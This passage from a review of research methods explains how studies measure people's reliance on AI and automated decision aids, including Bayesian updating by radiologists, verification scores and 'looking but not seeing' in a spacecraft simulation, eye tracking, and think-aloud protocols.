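More recent work has extended the method. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* applied it to clinical advice and found, in two experiments, that evidence accumulated at the same rate whether the advice came from an AI or a human. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* supplies code for the air traffic model, which should make it easier for others to test. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* compared performance with and without an aid in a shape-sorting task and found that valid advice generally did not change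 decision efficiency, although it helped with difficult shapes.

Few workplaces could provide thousands of comparable, precisely timed decisions from each person. Strickland and colleagues suggest that field researchers instead look for the pattern in the table, in which correct advice raises accuracy and incorrect advice lowers it and slows people down.

### How radiologists update their beliefs

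Stated probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers, because researchers can calculate how far the advice moved a person's belief. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

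The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They fitted the equation

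log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the patient has the disease than when the patient does not. Under Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence accounts for what the radiologist already knows.

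In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists weighted their own information almost correctly but gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call the first error "automation neglect" and the second "signal dependence neglect", which is a broader form of the double counting described in the previous section.

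Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without. If the AI has picked up something she could not have seen, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the fitted weights, she raises it only to 34%. If the AI is instead responding to a shadow on the lung that she has already taken into account, its output adds nothing and she should stay at 20%, but she still goes to 34%. If her hospital told her to give the AI more weight, her estimate would be better in the first case and worse in the second.

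The results for different kinds of case helped Agarwal and colleagues separate the two errors. A person who only underweights the AI adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but by too little, so advice should never make her decisions worse. The radiologists did better with advice when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. When that probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although Bayes' rule would have lowered them. Of the models that Agarwal and colleagues compared, only the one with both errors reproduced this.

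Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and radiologists spent about 4% longer on cases with the AI's help. Fear of being held liable for a missed disease, which Agarwal and colleagues also consider, fits the results poorly. It might make radiologists raise their estimates readily but hesitate to lower them. Yet they improved when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, which they could hardly have done without lowering some estimates.

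The radiologists needed to learn what the AI's output adds to their own reading. The people in the previous section who judged true-or-false statements were instead overconfident in their own information and needed to doubt themselves more.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Like the tiebreak procedure, this keeps the two judgements separate. However, this advice is for radiologists as a group, and 48% of them improved on average with the AI's help.

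### Telling rival strategies apart

A model can fit a person's choices perfectly and still describe the wrong strategy. When the AI disagreed with him, user X followed 75% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. A signal detection model gives him a d′ of 0.42 and describes him as considering all the advice but judging it poorly. His totals would be the same if he copied the AI without thinking in half of the disagreements and followed 50% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice in the other half. His d′ when he was paying attention would then be 0.84. Training him to recognise errors makes sense if he considers all the advice, but if he often copies the AI without thinking, he already recognises many errors when he pays attention and needs a reason to read the advice.

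A user who reads everything but judges poorly can produce the same totals as one who copies the AI's answer half of the time, so more answers of the same kind would never distinguish them. Response times might, since thoughtless copying should produce a cluster of very fast answers. An evaluator could also add a few test cases with errors too obvious for an attentive reader to accept. The poor judge would reject nearly all of these errors, while the user who copies half of the time would accept about half.

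Another test is to change the rewards. If Y compares advice with a threshold, paying her to accept more right advice should change her *c* but not her d′. When she follows 87% of right advice, she should follow 43% of wrong advice. If she instead responds to the payment by copying advice at random, she will follow about 76% of wrong advice at that point.

Y may accept advice whenever she is unsure of her own answer, as suggested earlier. Researchers can test this by recording her confidence before she sees the advice and comparing cases where she was equally unsure. If she follows right advice no more often than wrong advice in those cases, her confidence explains her choices. If she follows right advice more often, the advice itself or a second look at the question is helping her tell right advice from wrong.

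The radiologists' low weight on the AI also has several possible causes. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they reasoned badly from correct beliefs about the AI or reasoned well from mistaken ones. Only 16% said in a closing survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust can't fully explain the low weight. Researchers could show radiologists how the AI had performed on their own past cases and see whether *b* rises. To test whether the second error comes from counting the same evidence twice, they could compare an AI that reads only the X-ray with one that uses test results the radiologist hasn't seen. If it does, advice from the second AI should do radiologists much less harm.

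## Records of what users looked at and checked

In the earlier example, User Y's choices don't show whether she checks the AI's answers or simply follows them when she feels unsure. A record of what she opened and looked at before answering could help distinguish the two. Psychologists call collecting such records process tracing.

The method began with studies of ordinary choices, such as which flat to rent. In the 1970s, researchers placed cards face down on an information board, with a column for each flat and a row for each feature, and recorded which cards people turned over and in what order. Someone who turned over only the rents and took the cheapest flat had decided differently from someone who read every card, even if both took the same flat. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* summarises later work that describes how people give up some accuracy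 to save effort.

Researchers who study decision support have moved the board onto a screen as a click-to-reveal display, which hides each piece of information until the person clicks on it. Software can then record what they opened, in what order and for how long. Clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less than they would on an ordinary screen. An eye tracker avoids this problem by following the person's gaze across a normal display. It records fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot, and switches from one part of the screen to another. Logs of clicks and page views are the easiest record to collect, but they don't show what the person checks elsewhere, such as in a book or on a phone.

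### Verification scores

One of the most thorough uses of these records is a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants, all engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within safe limits. Now and then a fault, such as a leaking valve or broken sensor, set off an alarm, and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each shown for ten seconds after a click, and then had to order a repair. They also had to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so checking the aid competed with other work.

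Each fault had its own symptoms, so the researchers could list in advance the readings that someone would need to confirm or reject a diagnosis. From this list they calculated a verification score:

verification score = necessary readings opened between the alarm and the repair order ÷ all readings necessary to check the diagnosis

If checking a diagnosis requires four readings and the operator opens three of them before ordering the repair, the score is 0.75. Opening other readings, or opening the fourth after ordering the repair, does not raise the score.

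Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this score with what people did when the aid was wrong. Their 23 participants dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 correctly, failed to report two, and misdiagnosed the last, for which 74% of the participants ordered the wrong repair. About four-fifths of these people had not opened everything they needed, but the rest had.

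Those who accepted the false diagnosis had already scored lower on the first nine faults, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.89 for those who went on to catch the error. The aid was right about all nine, so counting correctly accepted diagnoses could not have shown who was at risk. This is a strong argument for the score, although it rests on one false diagnosis and only six people who caught it. Those six may also have understood the system better, which would have helped them both to open the right readings and to recognise the contradiction.

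All participants had heard in training that the aid could fail, but only half had seen it miss faults. Those who had seen misses opened more readings between alarms (19 a minute against 14), and only 18% of them overlooked the first fault that the aid failed to report, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not open more readings between alarms. People seem to become wary of the function they saw fail, so an evaluator needs to measure checking separately for each function.

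### Checking everything and missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that complete checking gave much less protection than these results suggest. In their first experiment, 42 of the 56 participants worked with one of three aids, and the other 14 had no aid. All three aids displayed a diagnosis. The second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the operator confirmed. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one.

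While the aids were right, their users ordered the correct repair almost every time. On average they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall during the session. A broader score, which also counted readings that were useful but not necessary, did fall. An evaluator with only the broader score might have thought that users were growing careless, when they had mostly learned which readings they could skip. Bahner and colleagues' participants opened only 60% on average, but that score counted all "relevant" readings, so part of the gap may come from the definition.

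To check a diagnosis of one of the hardest faults, people had to open readings, adjust the system and watch the effect. Users of the most automated aid often skipped the adjustment.

When the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 users followed it. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong and had perfect verification scores for that fault.

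While the aid was right, people who later caught its error and people who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, only those who caught the error slowed down. They probably slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, so an evaluator could not have used time per reading to predict who would miss the error. The completeness of people's checks would not have predicted this either, since nearly everyone had opened nearly everything.

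Manzey and colleagues suspected that some people had kept opening the readings but had stopped taking them in. They called this "looking but not seeing" and tested it in a second experiment, in which 88 students used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a final, false diagnosis. The participant then had to say which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) explain in *Misuse of automation* that participants had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for errors here.

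Eleven people accepted the false diagnosis, by three different routes:

| Route to the error | Opened every necessary reading? | Could report what the readings showed? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | No | Not relevant | 6 |
| Looking but not seeing | Yes | No | 4 |
| Discounting the contradiction | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four people who had looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other. The one person who knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis could not clearly explain why he had accepted it anyway. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall all the readings they had checked.

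The three people who reported a normal flow may have read the figure correctly and later misremembered it as what the diagnosis had led them to expect. Five people are also too few to show how common the second and third routes are. But all five would have seemed careful from a click log alone, and the distinction matters for preventing such errors. Software that blocks a repair order until the operator has opened every necessary reading could help the six who checked incompletely, but it would not help the other five.

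### How one failure changed trust and checking

The aid gave half of the 88 participants a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted its final diagnosis, which was also false, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error, five or 20, made no clear difference.

Manzey and colleagues also tracked trust, on a ten-point scale, in the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses. In the group that had not seen an early failure, trust rose for most of the session, then dropped sharply when the aid failed. In the group that had seen one, trust dropped immediately and recovered slowly, but never reached the other group's level.

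People who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This share did not clearly decline as their trust returned, although an evaluator who had only the trust ratings would have expected them to become less careful.

A gap of about five percentage points in checking seems too small to explain why 20% of participants in one half made the final error, compared with 5% in the other. Perhaps the early failure also made people read what they opened more attentively, which the score does not measure. With so few errors, the size of the difference in error rates is also uncertain.

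These findings may not carry over to someone who has a single decision to make and plenty of time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, concludes that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as other tasks did throughout the spacecraft experiments. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

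### Where clinicians look

Click-to-reveal displays suit a control panel better than a medical image, which doctors need to see whole. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) therefore used eye-tracking glasses in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each X-ray and was right in 18 of 24 cases. Half the participants could open a card that listed the part of the image to inspect and the signs to look for.

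When the AI was wrong, people with the card switched their gaze between the recommendation and the image 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the image for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3) and rejected more of the wrong recommendations (56.5% compared with 51.2%). Han and colleagues do not treat the difference in rejections as evidence of better diagnosis.

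Han and colleagues point out that switching may reflect uncertainty, a hard case or a demanding interface, so more of it is not necessarily better. People with and without the card both switched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but the wrong recommendations always came with the same six X-rays, which may have been harder to read. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because both saw the same images.

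Han and colleagues also logged whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card. Their figures imply that people without the card rejected about a third of all the wrong recommendations with none of these actions logged. Many had presumably just looked at the X-ray, which was always on screen, and a click log would not have recorded that.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study of only three radiologists, but it shows how similar scores can come from very different ways of reading. Each radiologist read 180 chest X-rays with boxes marking suspected lumps, as an AI might, and read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers set the boxes to mark 80% of the real lumps.

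| Radiologist | Accuracy with boxes | Typical reading time | Share of the lungs viewed | Lumps found in 12 X-rays with no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 14.6 s | 86% | 8 |
| 2 | 81% | 5.2 s | 53% | 2 |
| 3 | 82% | 13.2 s | 74% | 7 |

The times and shares are medians for X-rays where a box correctly marked the lump. All three radiologists were about equally accurate overall, but Radiologist 2 agreed with the boxes in 95% of cases and found almost none of the 12 lumps that the boxes missed. Without the boxes, Radiologist 2 found eight of those lumps.

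The eye-tracking data alone would not have revealed this, because Radiologist 2 was the quickest reader both with and without the boxes, and viewed slightly more of the lungs with them. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the boxes were wrong, and the eye-tracking data help to interpret it.

On the correctly marked X-rays, the boxes made the three radiologists read for about five seconds longer and view about ten percentage points more of the lungs. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. With the AI, they viewed less of the breast (9.5% against 11.1%) but looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds against 4.4). They also became more accurate. The chance that they rated a random examination with cancer as more suspicious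 than a random one without it rose from 93% to 97%. Using wide coverage as a measure of care would therefore have given these radiologists a lower score with the AI, even though their accuracy improved.

A narrower search is worthwhile only when the AI points to the right places. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from July 2026, gives results for what appears to be the same study. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

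Their eye movements changed much less. In these cases they made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and the fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain so many missed cancers. The readers may have looked at a tumour much as before and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, or they may have looked at it without noticing it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to ask readers what they had seen, as Manzey and colleagues did.

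### Whether people open the sources

The evidence for a chatbot's answer is often behind a link, and a log can record whether the user opens it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users seldom do. Of the chatbots studied, ChatGPT had the highest rates. Its users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The paper suggests that people judged answers by how plausible they sounded.

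Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded much more checking. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the model's answers clicked a link on about 56% of the questions and searched the web on 34%. Medical questions may make people more careful, but the search panel beside each answer may also have drawn attention to checking, as Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge. Logs from such an experiment are useful for comparing designs, but they don't reliably show how often people check at home.

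Records of ordinary conversations avoid this problem but capture less. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, notes that an answer can cite an "official notice" without linking to it. The transcript will show if the user then asks for the source or disputes the claim. But if the user looks up the notice in another window without saying so, the transcript will be the same as if they had believed the answer at once.

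### How much checking is enough

The other three groups in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment also saw how uncertain the model was, either about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning or about each word. People who saw it for each step checked less than those who saw no uncertainty. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was about 65% in both groups. (A separate analysis of right and wrong answers gives link rates of only 12% and 20% for the same people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

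The people who saw uncertainty for each step may have checked less because they had a better idea of where to check, not because the display made them careless in a way that accuracy didn't show. They searched the web about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right (34% against 16%), while those who saw no uncertainty searched about equally often in both cases. Both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers, so the group that checked more did not catch more errors. The questions were also hard to check well. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong.

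An evaluator can judge whether someone checked too little or too much only by knowing how useful the next piece of information would have been. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* describes a task designed to provide this information. In the main experiment, 54 people chose between two options by revealing facts about them one at a time. They lost three points for each fact they revealed and earned 50 for choosing the better option. The researchers had given every fact an importance value, which participants could not see, and had defined a range within which it was best to stop.

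Participants with an AI assistant that summarised their own notes chose the better option more often than those without it, and they opened about nine more facts. Some of this extra searching was wasted. When the most important facts came first, 47% of those with the assistant searched beyond the best range and 36% stopped within it. Few workplaces have a known best range to compare against. A doctor, for example, seldom knows how much a test will add until the result comes back.

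Time spent is even harder to grade than the number of items opened. In the spacecraft experiments, the people who slowed down were those who had noticed the error. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* uses time per fact as a measure of "processing efficiency", which suggests less time is better. In the mammography study that AuntMinnie describes, readers took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places, perhaps only because there was more to look at.

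An interface can also distort the times it records. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions from a language model, participants had to wait 20 seconds before they could confirm that they had read an answer. Someone who skimmed it in five seconds and waited would have the same record as someone who read for the full 20.

The same experiment provided more direct evidence of careful reading. Two-thirds of the answers violated a constraint, and participants could request changes in writing. A request to correct the violation would show that the participant had found it, however long they took and whatever they opened. The questions that Manzey and colleagues asked about the readings serve a similar purpose, but researchers can surprise a participant with them only once. After that, the participant knows a memory test may follow and is likely to read more carefully than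 usual.

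## What users say about their reasoning

Manzey and colleagues had to question their participants after the decision to learn that some had looked at the readings without taking them in. In the think-aloud method, people say what they are thinking while they decide, which can also reveal why they accept or reject advice.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes how to have people think aloud. The researcher tells them to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts as they occur, without describing or explaining them. Many people expect to have to explain themselves, so they first practise on something simple, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. Someone who has understood the instruction will say things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". These fragments may be hard to follow, but they show the order in which the person did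 the calculation.

The researcher records and transcribes the session, then splits the transcript into segments, each usually containing one statement or idea. Coders assign each segment to a category. For a doctor using an AI system, the categories might include forming a hypothesis, checking the advice against the patient's record, and adopting the advice.

Coding takes judgement, so a second person usually codes some or all of the segments independently. Suppose two coders read 100 segments and each mark ten as "checks the advice", but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 segments, because both also leave 85 unmarked. Yet two coders who each marked ten segments at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

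kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these coders' agreement is much weaker than it looks from the 90% figure. Even a high kappa shows only that coders apply the categories in the same way. Both may code a remark as checking when the user didn't check anything.

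### When to believe a spoken report

In the 1970s, many psychologists thought that people's accounts of their own thinking were useful for suggesting ideas but not for testing them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the usefulness of these accounts depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they are attending to at that moment. This is easiest when the information is already in words (Level 1) and takes an extra step when they have to put an image into words (Level 2). At Level 3, they have to select or infer what to report, such as when a driver names every hazard or a person gives reasons for an action. Ericsson and Simon argued that speaking changes people's thinking only if it makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

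"Why did you accept the recommendation?" is a Level 3 question. The user may have had no reason in mind and may have to work out a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. Ericsson and Simon accept this finding but think it has little bearing on thinking aloud, because Nisbett and Wilson's participants had to report things they had never attended to.

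They also give a way to judge individual reports. Someone who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but someone who immediately names goals that make sense for the problem and fit the other evidence probably remembers them. Similarly, a user who says she checked the AI's answer gives weaker evidence than one who can name the figure that didn't match.

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested whether thinking aloud changes how well people solve problems. Each of the 24 students worked on four kinds of problem, under a different condition for each kind. For every kind, some students thought aloud and others worked silently.

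| Problem | Change expected from Ericsson and Simon's account | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Solving anagrams | None | No clear change |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points |
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | Possibly worse, because it strains memory | Down 14 percentage points |
| Completing a visual pattern | Possible, because pictures have to be put into words | No clear change |

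Each comparison included only six students who thought aloud and six who worked silently, though each student solved 45 problems. Thinking aloud also slowed people down. Ericsson and Simon later cited more than 30 other studies in which thinking aloud, done properly, had not altered the course of people's thinking. But their account did not predict the effect on the gambles, which are the closest of the four tasks to an assisted decision. Russo and colleagues recommend testing for such effects in each new task, which requires only a comparison group that works silently.

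If speaking makes people more careful, a think-aloud study will underestimate how often users accept advice without considering it. These cases may also be hard to identify, because a transcript that doesn't mention the advice could come from a user who never thought about it or from one who considered it too quickly to put her thoughts into words.

Interviewing people after a decision can't disturb it, but relies on their memory. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and describe their thoughts immediately afterwards. The students left out or made up a substantial amount in all four tasks, judged against what other students said while thinking aloud. An interview at the end of a long session is likely to be less accurate, particularly if the interviewer asks how the person generally made decisions. Ericsson and Simon point out that such questions encourage people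 to generalise from whichever cases they remember.

### Saving effort or deciding better

Researchers were already using spoken reports to study decision support in the 1980s. Todd and Benbasat (1987), in *Process Tracing Methods in Decision Support Systems Research*, recommended them as a way to look inside the "black box" of the decision process. In *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, Todd and Benbasat (1992) reported that experiments had not supported designers' assumption that people would use a computer's help to analyse problems in more depth and therefore decide better. Perhaps people were using the computer to save themselves work instead.

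Todd's 1988 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, reports three experiments. In the first two, people thought aloud while choosing among five, ten or twenty options, with or without a computerised aid. The aid changed how they chose. In the second experiment, most people without the aid considered one option at a time and rejected it if it fell short on any feature. Almost everyone with the aid considered one feature at a time and dropped every option that failed on it. Someone choosing a flat this way might first remove all those above a certain rent, then all those too far from work.

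The final choices would not have shown this change of method, and they would have been hard to score for accuracy because they depended on personal preference. The spoken reports also showed that people with the aid processed no more information than those without it, which suggests that they did not use it to analyse the options in more depth.

In the third experiment, Todd changed the aid so that eliminating options took more work and comparing them on all their features took less. People adapted to whichever was easier, and some evidence suggested they would take up the more thorough method if the software reduced the work enough. Evaluators who see that users seldom check an AI's advice should therefore find out how much work checking takes before concluding that users are careless.

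Todd and Benbasat's 1992 paper describes two experiments with the same result, but they are probably the first two from the thesis, so the paper adds little independent support. Everyone in the experiments was thinking aloud. If this made them more thorough, as it may have with the gambles, people working silently would have saved even more effort.

### Intensive-care doctors and sepsis

AI systems can influence a decision without recommending one. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied this in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to remove fluid with diuretics, and whether to raise blood pressure with vasopressors. Guidelines leave much of this to their judgement.

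Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 doctors training as intensive-care specialists to think aloud over video calls about four complex cases, taken from real patients' records. Each doctor worked on one case without AI and on three with AI, each time with a different display. The AI found 100 similar patients and showed information about them, such as how often other doctors had chosen a treatment or how the patient in the case differed from them. The researchers call each such piece of information a reasoning cue, and they tested eight kinds in seven displays. They coded each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan that the doctors voiced.

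For one patient, the AI listed a history of heart valve disease as unusual, although the notes said that a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw this cue searched the record for other signs of heart trouble. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The AI's data favoured the opposite decision, so anyone who compared only the final treatments with that decision would have concluded that the four doctors had ignored the AI.

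For another patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics somewhere. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. The treatment orders alone would not have shown that the other three had considered diuretics and decided against them. The doctors gave differing accounts of whether the AI had influenced them, so Sivaraman and colleagues found this pattern by comparing the groups rather than relying on any one doctor's account. With so few doctors, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The researchers also noticed the gap while looking for patterns, which makes a chance finding more likely.

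The researchers were not entirely consistent in how they treated the doctors' own accounts. Many doctors agreed with a cue but denied that it had affected them, and the researchers did not count these cases as influence. With the diuretics, they inferred an influence whatever the doctors said. This is defensible, because they had a comparison group for the diuretics and often had none elsewhere, but the number of influences they found depends partly on when they accepted the doctors' accounts. At least two researchers coded each transcript and settled disagreements by discussion, so readers can't tell how often they initially disagreed.

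The instructions also differed from Ericsson and Simon's. The interviewer asked the doctors to explain their reasoning as if to a trainee who was shadowing them. This is a Level 3 request, and Ericsson and Simon say that people who have to explain themselves tend to adopt more orderly strategies. The setting was fairly natural, since doctors in teaching hospitals explain their thinking to trainees, but it may still have made them respond to the AI more thoughtfully than they would alone on a night shift.

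The study by Sivaraman and colleagues is most useful for showing how a cue can work, for example by prompting a doctor to recheck the patient's record, which a larger experiment could then measure. The study did not test whether any cue improved decisions.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, combined an experiment with written accounts from a much larger group. They asked 208 people online to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents it had based its verdict on, then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research". One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third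 saw neither.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. They also used it more often when the AI's stated certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they used it.

| | No explanation | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 54% | 52% | 58% |
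| Opened every document | 83% | 55% | 57% |
| Said the decision was based on the evidence | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Said it was based on the AI's certainty | 35% | 27% | 31% |

Many people opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, but the final decisions alone would have suggested that the explanations had no effect. People's accounts of how they used evidence would not have revealed the difference either, since they were about the same in all three groups. People with an explanation may have counted the passages it quoted as evidence, or may have opened one document and found it sufficient. Evaluators who ask whether someone used the evidence therefore also need to ask which evidence the person used and where they read it.

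The written answers showed a misunderstanding that neither the decisions nor the log could have revealed. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable each source was from the document's style. One wrote of siding with the AI when the evidence had numbers and data "from respectable sources". Nothing on the screen identified a source, so statistics alone seem to have made a document look respectable.

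Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory, and the windmill claim suggests why. The AI judged the claim false with 31% certainty, citing a sentence from one document as a reason to be more certain and part of the same sentence as a reason to be less certain. A low usefulness rating would have shown that people disliked such explanations, but not what confused them.

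These answers have the weaknesses of any report given afterwards. Participants wrote them after all eight claims, so they had to generalise across cases, and those who had accepted a verdict without much thought could easily have described a more careful method. The tick-box answers about what each decision was based on came sooner, but the list may have reminded people of sources they had hardly used.

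Warren and colleagues also used thinking aloud to improve the experiment before they ran it. In their first version, participants decided whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The first three people who tried it mostly read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Warren and colleagues then asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The two people who tried this version paid more attention to the AI. Without these sessions, the researchers might have taken correct answers to mean that people were judging the AI well. Because the revised task directed participants to the AI, other fact-checkers may give it less thought than they did.

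### Questionnaires on effort and engagement

Transcribing and coding take so long that most think-aloud studies are small. A questionnaire can go to thousands of people. After each case, for example, the sepsis doctors rated from 1 to 10 how mentally demanding it had been. Such ratings are quick to collect, but a high one could result from either a doctor checking the advice thoroughly or a confusing display.

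In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025) propose a questionnaire to measure cognitive engagement, by which they mean critical thinking and reflection during the decision. Brain recordings and measurements of pupil size can capture some of this, but they require equipment and expertise. Fischer and Schraffenberger adapted statements from seven existing questionnaires, mostly from education and healthcare. Respondents would say how far they agree, for example, that the system helped them to "explore alternative solutions" or that they feel in control of the decision.

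Fischer and Schraffenberger describe three phases in developing a scale: collecting statements, building and shortening the scale, and testing whether it is reliable and valid. They have begun only the first, so they have only a list of possible statements so far. In the second, researchers would have to test whether users understand the statements as intended and check statistically which ones belong together. For the scale to be reliable, people in similar circumstances would have to give similar answers.

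The wording also determines what the scale measures. "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation", where DSS means decision support system, is about the software, while "I evaluated the machine recommendation" is about the user. Fischer and Schraffenberger prefer items about the software. But on those items, a doctor who checks everything despite a badly designed system would get a low score. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors check the AI's advice therefore needs items about the user.

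Several of the statements are about confidence, which can be high because someone has thought hard or because they haven't thought at all. Fischer and Schraffenberger recognise this and suggest balancing these statements with others about reflection and alternatives. Scoring confidence separately would be safer, so that overconfidence can't offset a lack of checking.

They also suggest that the scale could remind people to think critically. If it does, giving it between cases would change how people handle the next case. Researchers would have to give it once at the end, when people remember less, or give it to only some participants and compare their later decisions with everyone else's.

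The hardest part of validating the scale would be showing that people who score high actually engage more. Researchers could give the scale to people in the spacecraft simulation and compare their answers with what they opened and what they can recall. The most informative participants would be those who look at the information without taking it in and accept a false diagnosis. They may sincerely agree that they evaluated the recommendation. If they do, the scale measures whether people feel they were careful, and a hospital could not use it to tell whether its doctors would notice an error.

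## Trust and confidence ratings compared with behaviour

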